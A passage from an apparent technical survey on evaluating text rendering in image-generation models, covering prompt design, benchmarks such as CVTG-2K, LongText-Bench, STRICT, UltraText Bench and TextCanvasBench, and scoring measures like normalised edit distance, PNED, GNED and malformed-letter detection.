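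A region is one piece of text with its own place in the picture, such as a shop name or a menu. With several regions, a model can get one string right and leave out another, which a test with one string per picture can't reveal. Tai, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Text Insulation and Attention Mechanisms for Complex Visual Text Generation*, give the example of a mountain road that should have a billboard reading "Adventure" and a car window reading "Drive", but the word on the window is missing.

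Prompts with more regions usually contain more text, so it is hard to tell which of the two causes errors. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues varied them separately in a small experiment. They took 12 scenes, each with four fixed facts such as the price of a dish, added surrounding text to reach 256 or 1,024 characters, and requested either 4 or 16 separate text containers. Going from 256 to 1,024 characters lowered the share of facts drawn correctly by 12.6 percentage points for Seedream 5.0 Pro and by 22.9 points for Boogu-Image Turbo. GPT-Image-2 lost 3.1 points and Nano Banana Pro gained 1.0. On one menu, Seedream changed a price from "per skewer" to "per portion" when the surrounding text grew.

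Splitting the same text among 16 containers instead of 4 had no clear effect. Seedream improved by 6.4 points and Boogu-Image lost 14.3, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. With 12 scenes and one image per condition, the test could have detected only a large effect. Almost all of the loss from longer text came from the Chinese scenes, where Seedream lost 23.2 points and Boogu-Image 45.3, compared with 2.1 and 0.6 in the English scenes.

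### Words, codes and scripts

A model may draw FRESH BREAD correctly because its training images included many bakery signs. Testing whether it can copy letters requires strings that no caption contains. HSERF DAERB, which spells each word backwards, has the same letters and length but no meaning. Fallah and colleagues found that gibberish isn't always harder to render, so a test should include both real phrases and gibberish, matched for length, and report their scores separately.

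The large public prompt sets consist mostly of meaningful text. The closest thing to random strings in *UltraText Bench* is a set of placeholder codes, such as TELCODE-A0001, that stand in for phone numbers and must be reproduced exactly. A high score on a test without such strings may not carry over to serial numbers or unusual surnames.

The lettering in a prompt and the description around it can be in different languages. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues wrote a Chinese and an English description for each picture but kept the lettering the same. For seven of the nine models, scores in the two versions differed by about one point or less. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large fell from 25.0 out of 100 with English descriptions to 5.7 with Chinese ones, and FLUX.1 [dev] fell from 38.4 to 20.4. Since the lettering was the same, these two models must have had trouble with the Chinese instructions. A test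 that switches both languages at once could not distinguish this problem from trouble drawing Chinese characters.

Testing only in English can be badly misleading. On the easiest prompts in *UltraText Bench*, GPT Image 1.5 scored 97 in English and 39 in Chinese. However, matching the number of characters doesn't make prompts equally hard in two languages, because a Chinese character usually has more strokes and carries more meaning than a Latin letter.

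### Surface, scene and layout

Black text on a plain white page is the simplest case and comes closest to testing spelling alone. A street photograph adds perspective, shadows and worn paint. A bottle label curves, and a receipt needs narrow lines with the prices in a column. Without a variety of scenes, a tester can't tell whether a model that renders text well in clean documents can also do so on a shopfront.

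Layout demands specify where each string goes and what it looks like. One prompt by Tai and colleagues describes a travel brochure with a large, bold, orange title and a package deal in small black type. These demands test whether the model applies each instruction to the right string. Without them, an image could pass with a correct price beside the wrong item. But every added demand is another way for an image to fail, so a test should also include prompts without them. Tai and colleagues specified size, colour or font in only half of their prompts.

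### Marking the words to draw

The prompt has to make clear which words belong in the picture. Most testers put them in quotation marks, which may also help the model place the text. While a model draws, it weights the prompt's tokens differently for each area of the picture. These weights are called attention. Tai and colleagues measured them in 100 images that Qwen-Image had drawn successfully. Attention to the closing quotation mark gathered in the area where the text would appear, earlier and more strongly than attention to the words.

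They then used the mark's position to strengthen the link between that area and the quoted words. Without retraining, the share of correct words on a set of hard English prompts rose from 63% to 74%. They didn't compare quoted prompts with unquoted ones, but the result is a good reason to quote every target or none, because otherwise a difference between two groups of prompts might come from the punctuation.

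*STRICT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried eight wordings of its instruction and found no significant difference between them. All eight put the text after a colon, without quotation marks, so the comparison doesn't show whether quoting the text makes a difference.

Computer code often contains quotation marks, so the UltraText team put passages of code in a marked block instead of quoting them. For ordinary scenes, they replaced instructions like "The image must contain the following text" with descriptions of a surface and the words on it. They also ran a script to confirm that every target string appeared word for word in its prompt. Without this check, a model can lose points for a typo in the prompt.

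### From single words to long documents

The first prompt sets for text rendering had very little text to render. CreativeBench, released with GlyphControl, had one word per prompt. MARIO-Eval, released with TextDiffuser, averaged three words, and the AnyText benchmark averaged about four. The table shows how the sets grew. For the first five sets, the averages cover only the English prompts.

| Prompt set | Year | Size | Characters to draw | Regions |
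|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreativeBench | 2023 | 400 prompts | 7 on average | one |
| MARIO-Eval | 2023 | 5,414 prompts | 15 on average | usually one |
| AnyText benchmark | 2023 | 2,000 prompts | 22 on average | usually one |
| CVTG-2K | 2025 | 2,000 prompts | 39 on average | 2 to 5 |
| LongText-Bench | 2025 | 320 prompts | 158 on average | varies |
| STRICT | 2025 | 16 text lengths | 5 to 5,000 | one page |
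| UltraText Bench | 2026 | 432 prompts | 278 to 5,230 | 4 to 12 |
| TextCanvasBench | 2026 | 1,600 samples | 4 to 8,423 | 1 to 59 |

CVTG-2K, the prompt set by Tai and colleagues, tests whether a model can render several strings in one image. OpenAI's o1-mini wrote the prompts by describing a scene and then adding text that might appear in it. About 20% of the prompts have two text regions, 30% have three, 30% have four and 20% have five. AnyText and TextDiffuser-2, older systems built specially for lettering, got 18% and 23% of the words right, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large got 65% and Qwen-Image 83%.

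Tai and colleagues also selected 200 of the hardest English prompts. Qwen-Image got only 63% of the words right on these, although the text was only two characters longer on average (41 instead of 39). Length therefore can't explain the drop, but selecting the hardest prompts lowers scores whatever makes them hard.

LongText-Bench tests longer passages. In *X-Omni*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose eight settings, such as slides, posters, web pages and dialogues. GPT-4o wrote 20 prompts for each setting, half with shorter text and half with longer. People then reviewed the prompts and adjusted their lengths. The English texts are mostly 10 to 50 words long. The Chinese texts have 20 to 40 characters in the short group and usually more than 60 in the long group.

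When the test was released in 2025, scores varied widely. On the English prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.956 out of 1 and FLUX.1 [dev] scored 0.607. Many leading models now score between 0.94 and 0.98, and small differences in that range are weak evidence of how well models render text in denser pictures. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that the model's faster Turbo version produces visible flaws in dense layouts but still scores high. The paper attributes this to the test mainly using texts under 100 characters. That explanation fits the Chinese prompts better than the English ones, which average 158 characters.

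### STRICT and the effect of length

Zhang and colleagues designed STRICT to find the text length at which models fail. They took passages from Wikipedia in English, French and Chinese, cut them to fixed lengths and asked the models to render each as a plain typed page. OCR software then read the images, and the score was the normalized edit distance from the original, which runs from 0 for identical text to 1 for text with nothing in common. They tested the strongest of their ten models on up to 5,000 characters and the weakest on up to 300. The table gives some of the English results.

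| Model | 50 characters | 200 | 800 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Recraft V3 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.73 | – | – |
| Imagen 3 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 | – |
| FLUX 1.1 pro | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.96 | – |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 were far ahead of the other models and stayed fairly accurate up to about 800 characters in English and French. Beyond that length, their errors grew quickly.

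Zhang and colleagues say that most diffusion models got markedly worse beyond about 200 characters, and suggest that text encoders with short input limits are partly responsible. The figures only partly support this. Imagen 3 and Recraft V3 did get much worse with length, but Seedream 3.0 and FLUX 1.1 pro were already failing at 50 characters, so their errors have little to do with long input.

Some models ignored the instruction. Zhang and colleagues measured this by counting the images in which OCR found less than 1% as many characters as the prompt contained. FLUX 1.1 pro did this more often as the text got longer. For a passage about Asia, it drew a map of the continent instead of a page containing the passage. A plain page is therefore a less neutral test than it looks, because some models treat the text as a description of the picture.

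The Chinese results need more caution. Seedream 3.0 had an error of at least 0.94 at every length, so almost nothing matched. Yet Geng and colleagues gave the same model 0.878 out of 1 for Chinese on LongText-Bench. The gap could come from the plain page, the English instructions around the Chinese text, or the OCR software, which Zhang and colleagues admit sometimes fails on text that people read easily. Models may also have seen Wikipedia passages in training, which may make them easier to draw than new text such as a price list.

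### Dense scenes in UltraText Bench

*UltraText Bench*, from October 2026, spreads long texts over many surfaces. It covers 24 kinds of scene in six groups:

- signage and labels
- printed documents
- commercial papers such as menus and receipts
- digital interfaces
- structured data such as forms and code
- creative formats such as comics

The test has 432 prompts covering 24 kinds of scene, with three prompts per scene at each of three difficulty levels in both English and Chinese. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the prompts and people revised them by hand. The team wrote the English and Chinese prompts separately instead of translating them, so that names, prices and customs would fit each setting.

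Every prompt has four to twelve text regions and contains all the text to draw. A separate reference record lists each region's exact text, its place in a three-by-three grid, its size, its type, its carrier (the object or surface the text appears on) and its importance. The automatic judge, a vision-language model called Q-Judger, receives this record along with the finished image. The image model does not receive the record.

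The judge gives six ratings, which the team combines into four. Fidelity, which covers correct and complete text, counts for 60% of the composite score. Clarity, the legibility of the letters, counts for 30%, and spatial quality and fit with the scene count for 5% each. The team generated four images per prompt from each of 24 model configurations. The table shows the average size of the prompts at each level and the composite scores of four models.

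| | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English characters per prompt | 490 | 1,023 | 2,387 |
| English regions per prompt | 4.7 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Chinese characters per prompt | 395 | 627 | 744 |
| Chinese regions per prompt | 4.9 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-Image-2512, English | 86.50 | 71.57 | 42.86 |
| Qwen-Image-2512, Chinese | 89.47 | 67.44 | 49.90 |
| Boogu-Image-0.1-Base, English | 84.16 | 76.42 | 57.67 |
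| Boogu-Image-0.1-Base, Chinese | 87.75 | 78.11 | 83.23 |
| GPT Image 1.5, English | 97.28 | 92.32 | 77.21 |
| GPT Image 1.5, Chinese | 39.18 | 23.54 | 18.22 |
| GPT-Image-2, English | 99.73 | 99.58 | 99.36 |
| GPT-Image-2, Chinese | 99.32 | 99.48 | 98.61 |

The best argument for including hard levels is that Qwen-Image-2512 and Boogu-Image-0.1-Base score almost the same on the easiest English prompts but 15 points apart on the hardest. Overall scores ranged from 7.48 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to 99.35 for GPT-Image-2, with Nano Banana 2 second at 97.00. Boogu-Image-0.1-Base scored highest among the openly downloadable models, at 77.89.

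Text length and the number of regions rise together, so comparing the levels can't show why the scores fall. Each level also has its own prompts, with only three for each kind of scene and language. This may be why Boogu-Image's Chinese score rose between the middle and hardest levels, where the average text grew by less than a fifth.

The separate ratings are often more useful than the overall score. The fast version of Z-Image, an open model from Alibaba, scored 3.8 points higher than the standard version on clarity but 14.8 points lower on fidelity, meaning its letters were easier to read but more often wrong. Because of the weighting, an image with a zero for correct text and full marks on the other five ratings would still score 70 overall.

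The test is nearly saturated for the best models. The judge gave full marks on all six ratings to 83.6% of GPT-Image-2's images, including the 5,230-character page of computer code, which has visibly deformed letters. Ten people helped evaluate the automatic scores, but the paper gives no figures for how well they agreed with the judge. Small differences between the top models therefore mean little.

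### Layout and meaning in TextCanvasBench

For TextCanvasBench, published in November 2026, Zhaoqianqian and colleagues collected about 10,000 real images from public websites and kept 1,600 with legible, substantial text. Gemini 2.5 Pro described each image and transcribed its text, and the team corrected its output against the image. The images fall into eight areas, including infographics, posters, road signs and academic slides. The average prompt has 634 characters in about eight regions, though a few very long pages raise that average.

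Each image gets four scores from 0 to 100, and the overall score is their plain average. The first score measures how well formed the letters are, and the second measures how much of the full text is present and correct. Both use a transcription by TextPecker, a model that also marks malformed characters. The third score covers layout and style, using 33,262 fixed checks across all prompts, such as whether a title is white or appears in the top left. The fourth uses 39,387 checks of whether the image conveys the right facts, including which value belongs to which label.

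Splitting the scores this way catches errors that a spelling score misses. In a test with 24 of the original images, the team swapped text so that values sat beside the wrong labels. The text score fell by only 0.2 points, while the score for the affected facts fell by 100. The table shows how nine models did with English descriptions.

| Model | Letter shapes | Text | Layout and style | Meaning | Overall |
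|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 97.7 | 70.8 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 91.2 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 95.5 | 66.1 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 88.5 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 94.7 | 64.1 | 95.6 | 91.3 | 86.8 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.5 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| Boogu-Image-0.1-Turbo | 89.4 | 55.6 | 94.5 | 73.8 | 79.7 |
| GLM-Image | 93.2 | 51.2 | 79.5 | 60.2 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 84.2 | 39.5 | 90.2 | 61.3 | 70.1 |
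| FLUX.1 [dev] | 71.0 | 12.8 | 51.5 | 17.1 | 38.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 50.1 | 5.9 | 36.4 | 7.8 | 25.0 |

No model scored above 71 for text, although GPT-Image-2 passed 99% of the checks on meaning. An image with nearly every name, number and unit right can't contain much wrong text, so some of the missing points probably come from the transcription or from the way the score matches strings.

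The test also separates GLM-Image and GPT-Image-2, which are only 0.004 apart on the Chinese half of LongText-Bench. With Chinese descriptions, GPT-Image-2 leads by 4.5 points on letter shapes, 17.9 on text, 17.4 on layout and 37.9 on meaning. LongText-Bench measures only how much of the text is right, so it misses much of this gap.

Some of the extra separation between models comes from the prompts. The team gave nine models 200 prompts from each of several tests and scored every image the same way, only for letter shapes. The gap between the best and worst models was 18.8 points on TextCanvasBench, 14.3 on LongText-Bench and 12.3 on CVTG-2K. The TextCanvasBench prompts in this comparison were longer than its usual ones, which probably helped widen the gap.

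The team compared Qwen-Image, Boogu-Image and GPT-Image-2 on prompts with up to 100 characters, 101 to 300, and more than 300 to test the effect of text length. Several scores rose from the shortest group to the middle one and then fell. All three models had lower text scores above 300 characters than in the middle group, with larger drops for Qwen-Image and Boogu-Image. GPT-Image-2's letter shapes stayed almost the same. The low scores on short prompts may come from unrequested text, since one extra word is a large error when the target has only ten letters.

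To check the rankings against human opinion, six graduate students scored 900 images from 100 of the test's prompts, using the same four criteria. Each image received three ratings. The team then compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result was 0.983 in both languages. For nine models, this means the automatic and human rankings differed only by a swap of two neighbours, which makes two of the differences 1 and the rest 0, giving 1 − 12/720.

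The published scores of CVTG-2K, LongText-Bench and a third test correlated less well with the students' judgments, at between 0.54 and 0.73. The comparison favours TextCanvasBench, because the students judged images made from its prompts and used its criteria. Rank correlation also ignores how close the models are. When the team generated images for 200 prompts three times, Qwen-Image and Boogu-Image Turbo swapped ranks between runs, so one run isn't enough to rank two models that close together.

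### A shop sign at three levels

An invented bakery sign shows how to raise the difficulty one step at a time. The target text starts with three lines of 11 characters each, counting spaces.

| Level | Prompt | Characters | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A photograph of a small bakery. A wooden sign above the door reads, on three lines, "FRESH BREAD", "RYE LOAF $6" and "OPEN 7 TO 2". | 33 | 1 |
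| 2 | A photograph of a small bakery. A wooden sign above the door reads "FRESH BREAD". A chalkboard to the left of the door reads "RYE LOAF $6". A small brass plate at the bottom right reads "OPEN 7 TO 2". | 33 | 3 |
| 3 | The same as level 2, but the chalkboard also lists "OAT LOAF $5", "FIG TART $4" and "NUT ROLL $2", and the plate also reads "SHUT MONDAY". | 77 | 3 |

Level 2 spreads the words from level 1 over more surfaces, and level 3 adds more words to those surfaces. If errors were independent and accuracy were 99% per character, about 72% of images would be perfect at levels 1 and 2 and 46% at level 3. A much lower score at level 2 than at level 1 would suggest that the model has trouble with several regions or with the smaller letters on the plate. The tester could rule out letter size by making all three surfaces the same size. The original three lines stay in every prompt, so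 the tester can also check whether the model still renders them correctly as the surrounding text grows.

The reference record for level 3, with the same fields as in *UltraText Bench*, looks like this.

| Text | Position | Size | Type | Carrier | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRESH BREAD | top centre | large | title | wooden sign | high |
| RYE LOAF $6, OAT LOAF $5, FIG TART $4, NUT ROLL $2 | middle left | medium | body | chalkboard | medium |
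| OPEN 7 TO 2, SHUT MONDAY | bottom right | small | data | brass plate | low |

If a model swaps the prices of the two loaves, 75 of the 77 characters are still right, but two of the four prices are wrong. If the brass plate appears on the left, every character is right and only the position is wrong. The scorer can catch both errors because the record lists each price with its item and each string with its position.

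All three levels are probably too easy for the strongest models of late 2026. The bakery prompt in *UltraText Bench* has four regions and 423 characters even at its easiest level, including a menu with four priced items. One of the benchmark's hardest sign prompts has ten regions and 1,546 characters. A tester can reach that size by repeating the same two steps, spreading the text over more surfaces and then lengthening it, and reporting a score after each step.

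## Scoring the text in an image

A test with thousands of images usually needs a program to score the text. The program finds the areas of each image that contain text, transcribes them, compares the transcription with the target strings and computes a score from the differences. An error at any of these steps can change the image model's score, even if the image's text is correct.

OCR software usually handles the first two steps with separate components. A detector draws a box around each piece of text, and a recogniser turns the contents of each box into characters. A vision-language model (VLM) can do both at once if the tester gives it the image and asks for a transcription.

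OCR programs can miss text at the detection step, before they try to read it. Koltsov, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) checked three programs by hand on generated images for *TIQA*, their study of how generated lettering looks to people. PP-OCRv5 found all the text areas in 98% of the images, EasyOCR in 94% and RapidOCR in 89%.

Before comparing a transcription with its target, Zhang and colleagues replaced every line break or run of spaces with a single space, since breaking a sign's text over two lines isn't a spelling mistake.

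### Comparing two strings

Suppose the target string is "OPEN DAILY 9 TO 5" and the image shows "OPEN DALY 9 TO 5". Inserting one letter repairs the text, so the edit distance is 1. The target has 17 characters, counting spaces.

One error matters more in a short string than in a long one, so most tests use normalised edit distance (NED). *POCA* (2026), a method for training image models to draw text, uses the common definition, the edit distance divided by the length of the longer string. For the sign, NED is 1/17, or about 0.06. Many tests report one minus NED as a similarity score, which is 0.94 here.

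Word accuracy is the share of the target's words spelled correctly in the image, here four of five, or 80%. Exact match is 1 if the whole string is right and 0 otherwise, so the sign scores 0. It suits someone who wants to print the image, but it gives the same 0 to a sign with one missing letter and a sign full of gibberish. For this reason, *POCA* uses normalised edit distance as its training signal.

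Now suppose the image shows "OPEN DAILY 9 TO 6". The edit distance is still 1, the similarity 0.94, word accuracy four of five and exact match 0. But a customer who reads 6 may arrive at half past five and find the shop shut, whereas one who reads DALY will still come at the right time. None of these measures accounts for what the characters mean. A tester can therefore report exact match separately for strings that carry facts, such as prices, times and phone numbers. The fact checks in *TextCanvasBench* serve the same purpose.

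Published scores also differ in what they divide by. Sampaio, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TypeScore*, divide the edit distance by the average length of the two strings. Zhang and colleagues report a character error rate, which divides by the length of the target, and a word error rate, which does the same with whole words. For one missing letter the choice barely matters. If the image shows the whole line twice, though, there are 18 extra characters, and the results are far apart:

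| Divide 18 edits by | Result |
|---|---|
| the longer string (35 characters) | 0.51 |
| the average length (26 characters) | 0.69 |
| the target (17 characters) | 1.06 |

The character error rate has no upper limit, because an image can contain any amount of extra text. If the edit distance is instead divided by the average length of the target and the detected text, a blank image scores 17/8.5, or 2, for a 17-character target. Sampaio and colleagues rescale their measures to a range of 0 to 1 before combining them. Published edit distances are comparable only if they use the same divisor.

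### Matching words in any order

Image models often arrange text in ways the prompt didn't specify, so OCR software may return the pieces in a different order from the prompt. If the target is "OPEN DAILY 9 TO 5" but the sign has "9 TO 5" on the top line and "OPEN DAILY" underneath, the transcription is "9 TO 5 OPEN DAILY". Every word is correct, but the transcription is 14 edits away from the target, for a similarity of 0.18.

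*LeX-Art* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced pairwise normalised edit distance (PNED) to handle such cases. PNED ignores word order. It computes the NED between every target word and every transcribed word, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. The score is that total plus 1 for each unpaired word, so lower is better.

Because PNED is a sum, it grows with the length of the text. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TIIF-Bench*, a test of how well image models follow instructions, give a small example. If the prompt asks for "cat" and "dog" and the image shows only "cat", PNED is 1. If the prompt asks for "cat", "dog", "cat", "dog" and the image shows "cat", "cat", PNED is 2, although half the words are missing in both cases. Their global normalised edit distance (GNED) fixes this by dividing by the number of words in the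 longer list:

GNED = (sum of NED over the pairs + |*m* − *n*|) / max(*m*, *n*)

Here *m* is the number of words in the target and *n* the number in the transcription. Both cat-and-dog images get 0.5. The table shows the shop sign's scores on all of these measures, assuming a perfect transcription.

| The image shows | Similarity | Target words found | PNED | GNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN DALY 9 TO 5 | 0.94 | 4 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
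| OPEN DAILY 9 TO 6 | 0.94 | 4 of 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 9 TO 5 OPEN DAILY | 0.18 | 5 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| OPEN DAILY | 0.59 | 2 of 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| the whole line twice | 0.49 | 5 of 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Word accuracy gives the duplicated line a perfect score because it only checks whether the target words are present. PNED gives the duplicated line and the blank sign the same score, but GNED does not.

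The wrong closing time is worse than the misspelled DAILY on both matching scores, but only because "5" has just one character, so one wrong character makes the whole word wrong. Neither drawing "TO" as "TQ" nor misspelling DAILY would mislead a customer, but the first would add 0.10 to GNED, more than twice as much as the second.

PNED and GNED ignore word order, so an otherwise correct menu that swaps the prices of two dishes gets a perfect score on both. *UltraText Bench* criticises PNED for this.

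Wei and colleagues compared each measure with people's preferences between pairs, using 100 cases generated by Qwen-Image, GPT-Image-1 and Nano Banana. All the measures used the same OCR output. The share of target words found agreed with people in 83% of cases, PNED in 94% and GNED in 99%. GNED's 16-point lead over simple word-finding is convincing, but its lead over PNED is five cases, mostly with long prompts, which is weak evidence from a sample of 100.

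Readers of published scores should check which GNED a paper uses. *WeGenBench* uses the same abbreviation for a "generalized" normalised edit distance, which matches characters instead of words and gives higher scores to better matches. This version largely ignores the order of characters, so FRESH BRAED would apparently get a perfect score when the prompt asks for FRESH BREAD. *WeGenBench* warns that the measure can overestimate accuracy.

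Two of its other measures use the separate pieces of text that OCR software returns. Its edit similarity joins the pieces in the order that gives the smallest edit distance from the target, then compares the result with the target as one string. This would give the reordered shop sign full marks if the OCR returned the two lines separately, but it still checks the order of words within each piece. Its sentence accuracy checks each piece for an exact match, so a perfect sign can fail if the OCR software splits one line into two.

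*WeGenBench* also computes character precision, the share of drawn characters that match the requested text, and character recall, the share of requested characters that appear. OPEN DALY 9 TO 5 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 16/17. The duplicated line has a recall of 1 and a precision of 17/35. Low recall points to missing text, and low precision points to extra or wrong text. A single edit distance can't distinguish these errors.

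### Two kinds of reader, two kinds of error

All of these formulas compare the target with a transcription, which may be wrong. OCR software often misreads decorative or very small lettering. If it reads a correctly drawn but ornate DAILY as DA1LY, a perfect sign scores 0.94 instead of 1. A VLM tends to correct misspellings because it has learned which words are likely. It may transcribe DALY as DAILY, and then the misspelled sign scores 1.

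Sampaio and colleagues measured both effects. They had people transcribe the text in 590 generated images and compared the results with transcriptions from five automatic readers. They told the VLMs to output the main text without correcting typos and to put an "@" wherever a shape didn't resemble any English character. The table shows the average normalised edit distance from the human transcription, using the average-length divisor.

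| Reader | Distance from human transcription |
|---|---|
| OCR software | 0.650 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.618 |
| GPT-4V | 0.340 |
| OCR software, with GPT-4o removing irrelevant text | 0.355 |
| GPT-4o | 0.315 |

The OCR software often failed to pick out the main text and added stray characters from shapes that weren't letters, so its scores were too low. The VLMs corrected typos and word order, so their scores were too high. The OCR figure somewhat exaggerates the difference in reading skill, because the VLMs were told to find the main text, while OCR software transcribes everything it finds. The study dates from 2024, and newer readers make fewer mistakes, but even the best of the five readers it tested was far from the human transcription.

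The only way to tell which reader is accurate is to compare each reader's output with what people read in the same images. A higher score for the image model doesn't show that a reader is more accurate, because a reader that corrects typos can make the text seem closer to the target than it is.

Sampaio and colleagues argue that using a weak reader mostly doesn't change the ranking of image models, because it makes similar errors on every model's images. They scored four image models with both GPT-4o and the less accurate LLaVA-NeXT, using a combination of three string measures on a scale from 0 to 1.

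| Image model | Score with GPT-4o | Score with LLaVA-NeXT |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.238 | 0.357 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.739 | 0.746 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.800 | 0.816 |
| Ideogram | 0.882 | 0.855 |

The order of the models stayed the same, but the weaker reader raised the worst model's score by 0.12 and lowered the best one's by 0.03, which shrank the gap between them from 0.64 to 0.50. Stable Diffusion XL's score with LLaVA-NeXT has a wide margin of error, so the size of its gain is uncertain. These four models were far apart to begin with, and errors of this size could easily change the order of models only a few points apart.

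The same study also compared its scores with human judgments of which of two images had more accurate text. When GPT-4o read the text, the combined score agreed with people on 71% of pairs. CLIPScore, which compares the image as a whole with the prompt and doesn't read the letters, agreed on 66%. The gap is probably this small partly because the transcriptions contained so many errors.

CVTG-2K uses OCR software to read the text in an image, while LongText-Bench uses a VLM. The two kinds of reader are likely to err in different directions, so a model's results on the two tests aren't directly comparable, even apart from the difference in prompts.

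### Marking malformed letters

There is also no good way to transcribe a letter that is almost right. If an R has an extra leg, the reader can write R, which hides the defect, write a different letter, or leave it out.

In *TextPecker*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that existing systems for reading text in images rarely notice defects such as blurred or distorted letters. They either guess the intended letter from context or skip the defective parts. Both can make a score too high, although skipped text counts as missing if the formula compares the transcription with the full target.

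To measure the problem, they asked readers to flag the malformed characters in generated images. An answer counted as correct if the number of flagged characters was between 0.7 and 1.43 times the true number. They also tested how well each reader transcribed the well-formed text. The table gives results for whole images. F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is the best possible score.

| Reader | Malformed characters, English (F1) | Normal text read, English | Malformed characters, Chinese (F1) | Normal text read, Chinese |
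|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5 | 0.00 | 72% | 0.02 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.11 | 42% | 0.06 | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 56% | 0.23 | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.03 | 81% | 0.02 | 94% |
| TextPecker, based on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.86 | 92% | 0.93 | 97% |

Zhu and colleagues trained TextPecker, their reader that marks malformed characters, on about 1.4 million samples. Almost half came from generated images in which people had marked the defective characters. The rest were synthetic, and many of these showed Chinese characters in which a program had added, removed or swapped strokes. Chinese has more than 8,000 characters, too many for people to collect examples of every possible defect.

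The comparison favours TextPecker, because its test images came from the same process as its training images. The zero for PP-OCRv5 is unsurprising, since ordinary OCR software has no way to label a character as malformed. The VLMs had to flag defects and transcribe at the same time, which may have lowered their reading scores. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that general-purpose readers in 2025 could not reliably tell malformed letters from good ones.

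Zhu and colleagues compute two scores from TextPecker's output. The semantic score is one minus a word-matching distance like GNED, so a marked character counts as an error instead of as the letter it resembles. The quality score is

quality = 1 − *ω* × (malformed characters / all characters drawn)

with negative results set to 0. For testing, *ω* is 1, so one malformed character in 20 gives a quality of 0.95. For training image models they set *ω* to 5, which turns the same defect into 0.75, because strong models make such errors rarely but the errors are conspicuous.

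The choice of text reader and scoring formula can change a published result considerably. On the English half of LongText-Bench, Qwen-Image scored 0.935 on the benchmark's own measure and 0.844 on TextPecker's semantic score.

The choice of scoring method can even reverse a comparison. Zhu and colleagues trained two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one to maximise an OCR-based score and one to maximise TextPecker's. On CVTG-2K, the TextPecker-trained version led on the test's own OCR-based word accuracy, by 0.596 to 0.513, but the OCR-trained version led on TextPecker's semantic score, by 0.671 to 0.593. Zhu and colleagues argue that OCR-based measures overrate malformed text, but that doesn't fit these two models well, because TextPecker rated their lettering almost equally well formed, at 0.943 and 0.944. Something else must account for the disagreement, perhaps extra words, which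 word accuracy ignores and the semantic score penalises. Someone would have to check a sample of the images by hand to settle which version spells better.

### Legibility and correctness

Edit distance measures only whether the text is correct, so a test that reports it alone can miss an improvement or a decline in how the letters look. A sign with every letter right can still have broken strokes and uneven spacing, and a sign that misspells "OPEN DAILY" as "OPEN DALY" can be printed in crisp, legible capitals.

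*WeGenBench* scores readability separately from whether the words are correct. Its readability score is the share of drawn characters that TextPecker does not mark as malformed. A model that draws the wrong words in well-formed characters can still score highly, so *WeGenBench* advises against using this score alone.

Koltsov and colleagues asked people to rate how the lettering in generated images looked, ignoring meaning and spelling as far as they could. They cut 10,000 pieces of text out of the images, and at least 50 people rated each on a scale up to 5. About 4,500 people gave more than 500,000 ratings. To take part, each had to rate at least eight of ten practice examples correctly. Under the study's definition, a correctly spelled string with broken strokes must score lower than a cleanly drawn misspelling.

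They then collected 1,500 complete images, using 30 text-heavy prompts, ten recent models and five seeds for each combination. One set of ratings covered the whole image. For the other, raters saw a version with everything except the text made white.

For every model, the average rating for the whole picture was higher than the rating for its text. The two ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 across all the images, and an average correlation of 0.51 even among five images that one model made from the same prompt. Bad lettering therefore seems to lower people's opinion of the whole image when the picture is text-heavy. Models that usually do well also got a few very low text ratings, which an average can hide.

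Koltsov and colleagues trained a small model, ANTIQA, on the ratings to predict how people will rate a piece of text. On the complete images, its predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the human text ratings. The confidence value that PP-OCRv5 reports with each transcription reached 0.76, so it is a useful indicator of legibility that needs no separate scoring step. The VLM Qwen3-VL reached 0.89 when it rated the cut-out pieces but only 0.45 when it rated whole images. Text may fill only a small area of a whole image, so small defects are easy to miss. Reading cut-outs one at a time may therefore also help a VLM transcribe text, though the study tested only ratings.

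Legibility and correctness can't be fully separated. The instructions for the text ratings told people to ignore spelling but also to mark down substituted characters as visual defects. A letter deformed enough to look like a different one is both a legibility problem and a spelling error. The ratings also cover only the Latin alphabet.

### Strings that were never drawn

Scores for legibility share a weakness, which is that they cover only text that exists. ANTIQA's score for an image is the average over the detected pieces of text, with larger pieces counting for more:

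image score = (sum of area × rating) / (sum of area)

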